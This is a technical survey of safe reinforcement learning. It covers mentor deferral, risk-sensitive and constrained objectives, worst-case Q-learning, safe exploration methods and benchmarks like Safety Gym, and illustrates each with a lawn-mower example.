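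In a simulation, several agents moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls, rewards and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The experiment supports the claim that asymptotically optimal agents run into trouble in practice as well as in the limit, though the grid was small and a fifth of its cells were likely to be traps.

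Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added a guarantee about harmful events. Their agent keeps a set of its most probable models of the world, large enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief. It chooses the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest. If that value is 0, it always defers to the mentor. In the two-door example, an agent with both worlds in its set would find that either door might lead to a reward of 0 forever, and would ask the mentor.

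"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor will, with probability at least 1 − δ over its whole lifetime, never cause an event that has not happened before. Either the mentor causes the event first or it never happens. The designers don't need to be able to define the event, as long as they have chosen a set of models suited to the class of events it belongs to. This is a safety guarantee in the narrow sense, since it limits particular events during learning and use.

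The agent also eventually matches its mentor, and its chance of deferring goes to zero. But the guarantee against an event lapses once that event has happened, so if the mentor slides into the pond once, the mower is no longer protected against sliding. The method is also intractable in general, because the agent has to compute its beliefs over an enormous set of possible worlds.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

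Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that counts the full loss from entering a trap. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and how an advisor would act in it. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability. An advisor who avoids the pond and otherwise acts largely at random can meet these conditions.

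The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans to follow the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates the choice and learns from what the advisor does. With one hypothesis for each version of the two doors, neither door passes the check, so the learner delegates, and the advisor's choice reveals which version is true.

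Kosoy's results depend on the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter to the learner. Total regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring all other factors, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations.

The other factors are large, though. Even if the unspecified constant is 1, with 100 hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the optimal action at least one time in ten, the bound guarantees a loss below a tenth of the maximum only when the horizon exceeds 5 × 10¹⁷ steps, or more than 15 billion years at one step per second. The learner's hypotheses must also include the true world from the start, which is a form of prior knowledge.

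### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. In each round, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99.9 per cent in each round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 37 per cent. The learner never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

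Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want this total to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to go to zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes if they are rare enough.

The local generalization assumption is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. On input x, replacing the mentor's action for x with the mentor's action for x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

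This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor on a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the inputs are points on a line of length 1 divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. With L = 1, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds can learn the safe action in at most about a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time, or in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is roughly 1 in 77,000.

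The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The learner uses a standard algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps the number of mistakes small, and the check keeps each mistake from being too dangerous. Total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks both go to zero.

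The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues settled this with their 2025 theorem on regret against a mentor. Their proof splits that regret into how much worse the learner's states are than those the mentor would have reached, and how much worse its actions are than the mentor's in the same states. The first part includes damage already done, which Mentee's guarantee leaves out.

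The bound on the first part relies on the fact that the learner never observes how dangerous its actions are. The learner's behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so its safety bound holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. One such definition is moving to a worse part of the environment than the mentor would have. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe under all these definitions must stay close to the mentor's path, and so earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

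How often the learner asks for help depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the 2025 algorithm asks for help on T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) of T steps. With one dimension, that is about 32,000 requests in a million steps, or 3 per cent. With ten dimensions, the learner asks on more than half of the million steps, and the share falls to a tenth only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of requests.

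Both versions also depend on the right measure of similarity. Two spots in a garden may be ten centimetres apart, one on level ground and the other on the bank. A mower that measured similarity by position alone might treat the second as familiar and drive onto it without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart, and that the learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant situation it has already asked about, not the description itself. But it must know this distance exactly, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that this remains a major open problem.

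## Early methods that did account for risk

Risk entered the theory of MDPs in 1972, 17 years before Watkins's thesis, when Ronald Howard and James Matheson published a risk-sensitive objective. Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like inventories and maintenance, later studied several others. Reinforcement learning researchers began to adapt these objectives in the 1990s.

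### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson replaced the expected return with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return and β sets the attitude to risk. When β is close to zero, this is roughly E[R] + (β/2)Var[R], so a negative β penalises variance and a positive β rewards it. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview that credits the idea to Howard and Matheson, uses the opposite sign. It also points out that the exponential reflects every moment of the return, not just the mean and variance.

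In the original garden with γ = 0.8, the bank policy has an expected return of 6.43 and a variance of 10.8. The level-ground policy always returns 5. If the mower has to pick one of these policies and keep to it, the level-ground policy is the better choice when β is below about −0.24.

A risk-averse mower that can change its plan still ends up in the pond as surely as the risk-neutral one, only later. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and with them the variation that the exponential penalises, so β is in effect multiplied by γ on every step. With β = −1, the best plan is to mow the level ground for ten steps and then mow the bank until the mower slides.

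In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Neuneier and Mihatsch listed this dependence on time as a drawback of exponential utility. They also thought it impossible to build a model-free algorithm for this criterion. Most work on exponential utility assumes known transition probabilities and rewards, but García and Fernández note an exception, a variant of Q-learning that Vivek Borkar derived in 2001 and 2002.

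### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP keeps reward and harm in separate totals. The planner maximises E[R] subject to

E[Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ

for each kind of cost i, where Cᵢ is the total cost and dᵢ its limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

Suppose a slide into the pond has a cost of 1, discounted at 0.8 per step like the reward, and the limit on expected cost is 0.2. The bank policy has an expected cost of 0.36, which exceeds the limit, and the level-ground policy has a cost of 0. The best policy within the limit mows the bank on a randomly chosen 48 per cent of passes and is worth 5.8. Such randomness is typical of optimal policies under a constraint. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) cites a 1996 result that with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal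 discount factors, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

A mower that meets this limit will still eventually slide with probability 1. The limit allows this because a slide 20 steps away counts for only about 0.01. An owner who wants at most a 20 per cent chance that the mower ever slides must leave the cost undiscounted. The mower could then mow the bank twice, at a total risk of 19 per cent, and stay on level ground afterwards. That plan is worth 5.69, but the mower must count its passes, because a policy that depends only on the current state can't stop after two.

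A constrained MDP with a correct model gives a safety guarantee in the narrow sense. The planner works out the policy before the mower moves, so the limit applies from the first step. But Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the planning methods of Altman's time needed that model. A learner that doesn't know how slippery the bank is can't tell which policies meet the limit.

### Worst-case Q-learning

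Heger (1994) wrote in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* that decision theory offered many alternatives to expected value, but that most reinforcement learning researchers had not yet considered them. His remark is better evidence that early researchers mostly overlooked these alternatives than a complaint made 20 years later would be, though he too was introducing a remedy and so had a reason to emphasize the problem.

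The remedy was Q̂-learning, a version of Q-learning for the worst case. Its update is

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, b) )

Q-learning averages good and bad outcomes, whereas Q̂-learning keeps the lowest estimate it has computed for each state-action pair. Its estimates can therefore only fall, and it needs no step size.

García and Fernández reproduce an example from Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second 310 + 2γ, so a learner that maximizes expected return chooses the first. But the first policy's worst return is 44 + 2γ, while the second's is 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximizes the worst-case return therefore chooses the second, which lowers its expected return by 1 and raises its worst return by 266.

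In the garden, the worst outcome of a pass along the bank is a return of 0, so Q̂-learning ends up with the most cautious policy possible, preferring the level ground at any discount factor. It behaves much less cautiously while learning. Its entries can only fall, so they have to start optimistically, at or above their correct values, for instance at 20, the largest conceivable return when γ = 0.9. As with R-MAX, the level ground's entry then drops to 19 after one pass while the bank's stays at 20, so a mower that always picks the highest entry goes along the bank until it slides. If the owner pulls it out after it has learned that the pond gives no reward, one more slide brings the bank's entry close to 0 permanently.

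Extreme caution can also produce bad final policies. In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning on a cliff walk with random outcomes and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. The learner jumped off the cliff from the start square. If every route might end in a fall, the worst case is always a fall, and jumping at once avoids the penalties for the steps before it.

Gaskett proposed a compromise called β-pessimistic Q-learning, which values the next state at (1 − β) times its highest entry plus β times its lowest. With β = 0.5, the learner was about as pessimistic as Q̂-learning but sometimes reached the goal. With β = 1, the method takes the minimum over the learner's own next actions, whereas Heger's minimax algorithm takes it over possible random outcomes. The two are therefore not equivalent, although García and Fernández describe β = 1 as the minimax algorithm. In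 the garden with γ = 0.8, even β = 1 values the bank at 5.4 and the level ground at 5, so the mower still chooses the bank.

Other researchers planned for the worst model instead of the worst outcome. In 2005, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui studied a planner that is given only a set of possible transition probabilities and maximises expected return under the worst of them. If the owner knows that the risk of sliding is between 5 and 20 per cent, the planner uses 20 per cent. With γ = 0.8, the bank policy is then worth 4.44, and the mower stays on the level ground. This is less pessimistic than planning for the worst outcome, which would treat every pass as a certain slide. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent of 2020 does something similar with the models to which it assigns high probability.

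### Weighting bad surprises

Neuneier and Mihatsch wanted a method between ordinary and worst-case Q-learning. They published theirs in 1998 and a longer account in 2002. After each step, the learner calculates how much better or worse things went than the table predicted:

d = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning updates a table entry by adding αd, where α is the learning rate and d is the temporal-difference error. Neuneier and Mihatsch first multiply d by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, where κ is a parameter between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the effect of positive errors shrinks to zero, so only outcomes worse than expected change the entry.

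With κ = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. For the mower, this is equivalent to raising the risk of sliding from 10 to 25 per cent. With γ = 0.8, the bank's entry settles at 0.75 × (2 + 0.8 × 5) = 4.5, below the 5 for the level ground. The mower prefers the level ground whenever κ exceeds about 0.29. However, the owner can't work out the probability of sliding from κ, and Geibel and Wysotzki note that there is no explicit formula for its effect on the value function.

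Neuneier and Mihatsch showed that for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, the table converges to a unique solution with probability 1, under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, the worst-case performance of the resulting policy approaches the best possible, but learning slows down. Those conditions include endless exploration, so the mower learns that the bank is risky by repeatedly sliding off it.

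They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to drop suddenly as it got higher. At each step the learner held either stock or cash, and it paid a fee when it bought stock. With κ = 0 it invested freely. With κ = 0.9 it bought in only five of the situations it could face, and the worst-case policy never bought, since the price could always fall. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting point, κ values of 0.2 and 0.4 reduced losses without noticeably changing the gains. A penalty on variance would have counted unusually large gains against the policy as well as large losses.

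The domain also made learning harmless. Neuneier and Mihatsch explain that a small investor doesn't move the price, so the learner can practise on past prices without risking money. A mower can't practise this way because it has no record of what would have happened on the bank.

### Limiting the probability of an error

Geibel and Wysotzki objected to measuring danger by the return. In a chemical plant, the return is the yield, and they thought it inappropriate for the same number to include the harm from an explosion that might kill people. A large penalty for explosions would make them rarer, but the operator still wouldn't know how likely one was.

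They instead marked some states as error states and defined the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering one:

ρ(s) = P(the learner enters an error state, starting from s)

The user sets a limit ω, and the learner looks for the highest-value policy whose risk is at most ω. Peter Geibel published a first version of this method in 2001 in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, which called the states to be avoided "fatal".

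An error ends the episode, so it can happen at most once. If it costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected undiscounted cost is exactly the probability of an error. The learner can therefore estimate risk in a second table, with almost the same update it uses for value. It then picks actions by the weighted sum

ξ × value − risk

The weight ξ starts at 0, so the learner first looks for the policy with the lowest risk and checks whether the limit ω is attainable. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk from some starting state exceeds ω. When value and risk have the same discount factor, a weight of ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The owner therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty, because the algorithm starts with a very large one and lowers it as far as the limit permits.

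For a fixed weight and a finite number of states, the learner is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the weighted sum if neither total is discounted and every policy eventually ends the episode. It also converges if both totals are discounted equally, but then it underestimates the risk. The search over weights is a heuristic and may miss the best policy within the risk limit. When neural networks replaced the tables, Geibel and Wysotzki could offer no guarantee in advance and could only estimate how the finished policy performed.

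One test used a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where a move went in the wrong direction 21 per cent of the time. The risk was not to exceed 13 per cent from any starting cell. The policy with the highest value exceeded this limit in two cells, but the algorithm found a policy that met it in every cell.

The other test was a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller had to keep the outflow near a target of 0.8 for 16 steps without letting the tank get too full or too empty. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their results with those of an analytical method that Pu Li and colleagues published in 2002. The figures are total squared deviations from the target, so lower is better.

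| Method | Up to 20% risk of violation | Up to 10% risk of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, outflow fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

Li and colleagues' method also fixes the outflow in advance, so the last row is the fairer comparison. There, learning did somewhat better at the looser limit and worse at the tighter one. Much of the advantage in the middle row comes from being able to adjust the outflow along the way. The learner needed no equations for the tank and no particular distribution of inflows, which was its main strength.

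They also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule on the tank, and changing κ made hardly any difference. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 hits the target exactly, so its return is perfect and never varies, but it lets the tank overflow or run low. Any method that measures risk by the variability of the return will therefore miss this danger.

As García and Fernández point out, however, the learner has to enter error states repeatedly to estimate how likely they are. Measuring a 10 per cent risk with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 episodes, about 90 of which end in an error. These errors do no harm in a simulated tank. The limit ω applies to the resulting policy, and nothing limits the errors made while finding it.

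### Changed objectives and changed exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two classes. The first changes the objective to include a worst case, a measure of risk or a constraint. The second keeps the objective but changes how the learner explores, either by giving it initial knowledge, demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or by using a measure of risk to steer it away from dangerous actions.

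All the methods described so far in this section belong to the class that changes the objective, and so changes which final policy counts as best. With a known model, this is enough for safety in use because there is no learning period. Without a known model, the learner still has to find out which actions are dangerous, and changing the objective doesn't provide that information. In the two-door example, a worst-case learner, a learner with κ = 0.9 and an ordinary learner all face the same two untried doors.

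García and Fernández note that their exploration class includes the class of methods that change the objective, since a learner with a different objective will also explore differently. Suppose γ = 0.8 and the mower acts at random on one step in ten, with half of those steps on the bank. Once an ordinary learner knows the garden, it prefers the bank, goes there on 95 per cent of steps and has a 9.5 per cent risk of sliding on each step. When the objective is changed by setting κ = 0.5, the learner prefers the level ground and goes to the bank on only 5 per cent of steps, which cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent, a nineteenth of the ordinary learner's.

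The remaining 0.5 per cent comes entirely from random exploration, so no value of κ can reduce it. The reduction also begins only after the mower has slid enough times to learn how to rank the two actions. The remark is therefore right about a learner that already has data, but changing the objective gives little protection to one that is just starting to learn.

García and Fernández in effect concede this elsewhere. They write that a learner can't avoid every undesirable state in a high-risk environment without outside knowledge, because it must visit such a state before it can label it undesirable. They also say that constraints on the return or its variance don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

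Some early work did change exploration. The survey lists a method from 1992 in which a teacher offers actions to the learner, and one from 1997 in which the learner asks for help. But García and Fernández acknowledge that some methods based on prior knowledge were designed to speed up learning and turned out to suit risky tasks as well. A demonstration that leads a robot quickly to the useful part of its environment also keeps it out of much of the rest.

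This early work shows that reinforcement learning research did not ignore risk before 2010. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about guarantees, because the convergence theorems for risk-sensitive learners describe only the final policy. Their proofs also follow Q-learning's and, like it, require endless exploration.

### The same criteria today

Several of these objectives are still in use. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) revisited a problem that Neuneier and Mihatsch had raised and gave a simple temporal-difference rule for an objective sensitive to both mean and variance. It also mentions a more recent measure, conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share of the total. For the bank policy with γ = 0.8, the worst fifth of outcomes average about 1.1, compared with 5 on the level ground.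 Unlike Heger's worst case, this measure accounts for how likely the bad outcomes are.

*Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) studies risk-averse learners that maximise total reward without discounting. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from the same year, explains that this is difficult because errors in the values may not shrink with each round of the standard calculation, as they do with discounting. For exponential utility, however, dropping the discount keeps β from fading, so a cautious learner stays cautious.

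Researchers also still consider the worst case over models. Wang and Si's 2026 analysis of the two doors, for example, contributes to the theory of robust MDPs. Constrained MDPs are also still in use, but now often without the assumption of a known model. In 2026, for example, Yu, Baek and Lee proved bounds on the constraint violations of a learner that is not given the transition probabilities at the start.

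## Safe exploration as a research problem

In 2008, four researchers at Siemens shifted the focus from the objective to exploration, asking how a program could learn to control an industrial plant without ever damaging it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues), they objected that the methods of Heger, of Neuneier and Mihatsch, and of Geibel either assumed known dynamics or tolerated undesirable states during exploration.

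### Fatal transitions and backup policies

Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward is below a chosen threshold. Because some dangers only show up later, they also classify states by what can happen after them. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens. A state that isn't supercritical is critical if at least one of its actions might cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

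They tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but too much fuel makes the combustion chamber hum, and strong humming can damage the turbine. Rewards below −1 count as fatal. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 5, the reward is about 2.3, roughly twice what the best policy earns on average. But this state is supercritical, because the humming is already growing so fast that the reward falls below −1 two steps later, whatever the controller does.

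Their learner needs a safety function and a backup policy. The safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took a given action and then switched to the backup policy. The backup policy leads the plant from a critical state to a safe one. In an existing plant, the ordinary controller may serve as the backup policy. The learner explores outwards in levels, trying every action that the safety function accepts in the states nearest the start before it moves on to states further away.

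In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule that kept fuel near 0.4. In the other, the learner derived a backup policy from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. Neither run produced a fatal transition, and policies trained on the data earned average rewards between 1.13 and 1.17, where the optimum is 1.17. The second run explored a smaller area because its worse backup policy led the learner to reject some harmless actions.

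Hans and colleagues did not prove that exploration stays safe. The safety function is itself learned, and they left estimating its errors to future work. The function works in the simulation because humming builds up smoothly, so the learner can infer something about severe humming from mild humming, whereas the mower gets no such warning before it reaches the bank in its garden.

The method also requires exploration to start in a safe state, and the garden doesn't have one. If a reward of 0 counts as fatal, the grass is critical, because mowing the bank might cause a slide, and the pond is supercritical. To create a safe state, the owner would have to add lawn from which the mower can't reach the bank in a single step.

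### Improving an existing policy

Hans and colleagues used an existing controller as a fallback. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used one as both a fallback and a starting point. Their method needs a safe baseline policy, but that policy can be far from optimal.

The learner first copies the baseline. It stores states together with the action the baseline took in each. A new state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one, and the learner then repeats the stored action. In an unknown state, the baseline chooses the action, and the learner stores the state and action as a new example.

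The learner then tries to improve on the copy by adding small random changes to its actions in known states. If a change takes it into an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the learner returns to a known one. To avoid learning from bad runs, the learner updates its examples only after episodes whose total reward is within 5 per cent of the best so far.

The size of the random changes, σ, sets the level of risk. García and Fernández tested several values of σ on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a helicopter and running a company. They compared their method with Geibel and Wysotzki's and with an evolutionary method that won a helicopter competition in 2009.

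In the parking task, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions, but the learner did only slightly better than the copied policy. The highest total reward came with σ = 0.09, which caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, or about one trial in six. Raising σ to 0.9 caused more collisions and lowered the reward.

The other tasks followed a similar pattern. In the helicopter task, a medium σ caused no crashes in 5,000 episodes and gave a total reward of −18.0 × 10⁷. A higher σ raised the total to −7.6 × 10⁷ but caused some crashes. The competition winner did slightly better, at −7.1 × 10⁷, but crashed many more times. In the business task, the setting that produced the highest profits also led to some bankruptcies.

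García and Fernández acknowledge that the method is completely safe only if the learner stops after copying the baseline. Even then, safety depends on conditions staying the same. When they tripled the random noise in the car's steering after the copying stage, the car kept hitting the walls even with σ set to 0. They suggest starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high, so the user may discover the safe limit by exceeding it.

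The experiments show that a baseline can make exploration much less harmful, but they provide no way to predict how much harm a given σ will cause.

### Being able to return home

In the same year, Moldovan and Abbeel published a method with a proof. They complained that authors present recoverability as "a harmless technical assumption" although it "rarely holds in interesting practical problems". When the assumption fails, the guarantees of efficient exploration no longer hold, and the learner may get stuck early. They compared this to skiing into a valley with no lift back up.

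Moldovan and Abbeel therefore make recoverability a condition on the learner's policy instead of an assumption about the environment. The learner starts in a home state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible MDP. It follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at time T, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

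P(the learner reaches home after time T) ≥ δ

This probability covers both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about the true MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel usually let T be random, with probability 1 − γ of a recall on every step.

Suppose the mower's home is the grass, each pass along the bank carries a known 10 per cent risk of sliding, and the chance of a recall is 1 per cent per step. A policy of mowing the bank once and the level ground afterwards is about 0.90-safe. A second pass along the bank lowers the figure to 0.81, and mowing the bank on every pass lowers it to 0.09. An owner who sets δ at 0.9 therefore allows one pass.

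When the recall time T is random, the condition limits only an average over recall times. A mower that stays on the level ground for 200 steps and then mows the bank on every pass is 0.88-safe, because someone will probably recall it before it reaches the bank. But if the recall comes after 300 steps, the mower is almost certainly in the pond. The method also allows a fixed T, so an owner who knows when the recall will come can avoid this problem.

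### Simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look more natural than theirs.

One approach is to label states or actions as safe or unsafe and forbid the unsafe ones. Their counterexample is an MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe policy use the same action in the same state. Similarly, in the garden, one pass along the bank may be acceptable when a hundred are not. Safety depends on how often the learner takes the risk, so it has to be a property of whole policies.

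Another mistake is to require only that a way home exists in every world the learner considers possible. Suppose the mower crosses a hedge and finds two paths. In one possible world the left path leads home and the right path leads into the pond, and in the other the paths are swapped. Both worlds contain a way home, but the mower doesn't know which path to take and has only an even chance of getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition avoids this mistake because the learner must use the same return policy in every world.

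The third approach is to average the possible worlds into one model and require safety in that model. Suppose the mower goes through a gate that swings shut behind it, and the gate is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. In the averaged model, each push opens the gate with probability 1/2, so the mower gets home within ten pushes 99.9 per cent of the time. In reality, a locked gate stays locked, so the chance of getting home is 50 per cent however often the mower pushes.

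### Making the condition computable

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They translated a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables, into a question about finding a way home. The learner believes that every assignment is equally likely, and each step on the way back works only if a particular part of the formula is true. A way home is possible exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, so an efficient method for checking safety would also solve the logical problem efficiently.

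They avoid this difficulty by enforcing a stricter condition that is easier to check. The learner uses the averaged model after all, but subtracts a penalty for each action whose outcome is uncertain. They proved that the result never overstates the true chance of getting home. Planning then takes two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary MDP problem.
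2. Find the exploration policy that collects the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to a penalised chance of getting home of at least δ. This is a constrained MDP.

Linear programming can solve both. The bonus can come from R-MAX or most other exploration methods, so the approach adds safety to existing algorithms.

The penalty makes the learner too cautious. If the gate is unlocked with probability 0.99, the calculation gives a 0.98 chance of getting home, which doubles the estimated risk. For a gate equally likely to be locked or unlocked, it gives a chance of 0 instead of 0.5. Underestimating the chance does not make the learner less safe, but the learner may refuse to explore places that meet the original condition.

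### Grid worlds and Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method on grids where each square has a random height from 1 to 5. The learner can move down any drop but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. A learner that explores without the method soon jumps into a pit it can't climb out of.

The experiments compared the safe explorer with R-MAX, with a version of R-MAX that favoured moves revealing many new squares, and with a Bayesian exploration method from 2009. The grids ranged from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40, with 1,000 runs on the smallest and 20 on the largest. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than the others. Its safety constraint kept it from getting trapped before it had seen much, although one would normally expect such a constraint to slow exploration.

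The second experiment simulated a rover on a real stretch of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps. Performance was measured by how much the rover reduced entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Explorer | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
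|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| Plain | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The plain explorer got stuck in a crater. An explorer that used the averaged model without penalties did just as badly, even with δ = 0.98, so the third counterexample matters in practice. No policy could meet δ = 1.

The rover learned most with δ = 0.70, but a plan at that level may carry a 30 per cent chance of not getting back. Someone sending a real rover would most want to know how often it would be lost at each level. Moldovan and Abbeel report one figure per setting on one piece of terrain, which isn't enough to show this.

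### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learner's belief. Suppose the mower is certain that the risk of sliding is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10. It would calculate that mowing the bank on every pass is 0.91-safe, when the true figure is 0.09. The Mars rover had height measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre, but a learner in an unfamiliar environment may have nothing comparable.

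The guarantee also applies to one plan at a time. The published algorithm replans after every step, treating its current state as home and applying the limit afresh. With δ = 0.9, a mower could plan a single pass along the bank, stay dry, and then plan another. After ten such plans, its chance of still being dry is 35 per cent, even though every plan met the limit.

A learner can satisfy the condition by returning home and still do harm, as a mower does if it cuts through a power cable and then drives home. The condition also forbids good actions that can't be undone. In the two-door example, the good room has no exit either, so a learner that could wait outside would have to keep waiting to be sure of being home when recalled.

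### From scattered papers to a research agenda

García and Fernández's 2015 survey grouped this work with the older research on risk under a broad definition of safety. It offered a classification but no theorem or benchmark.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. It classed safe exploration as a problem of undesirable behaviour during learning, separate from accidents caused by a wrong objective. Like the survey, it proposed research directions and did not prove a guarantee.

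*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) did offer a theorem. Abbeel coauthored this paper as well as the 2012 paper with Moldovan, but the definition of safety was different. A policy now counted as safe if its expected total cost stayed under a limit d, as in a constrained MDP. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy used during training to meet this limit, including policies computed by neural networks.

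Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. It runs the current policy, uses the data to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies, and moves to the best one whose estimated cost is within the limit. They proved that the true expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2η) γm / (1 − γ)²

Here η limits the average difference between the new policy and the old one, and m is the largest change in expected cost from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one in any state.

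With γ = 0.99, η = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the second term is 140. If the cost per time step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. The bound is useful only when policy updates are smaller or hardly affect cost. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is, but judged that its steps would be too small in practice.

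The theorem also assumes exact calculations. The working algorithm estimates everything from samples and simplifies the optimisation, so it sometimes produces a policy that breaks the limit. When that happens, it takes a step that only reduces cost. In simulations of running robots, it kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. A method with fixed penalties was much harder to tune. For a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

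A limit on expected cost permits a good deal of harm even when the learner always stays within it. Suppose a mower's slide has a cost of 1 and ends the run, costs are undiscounted, and the limit is 0.2 per run. If the mower collects 1,000 runs for each update, it can slide about 200 times per update without exceeding the limit.

### Safety Gym

By 2019, researchers had several algorithms for constrained learning but no common way to compare them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the aim as algorithms that are safe even while learning, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any.

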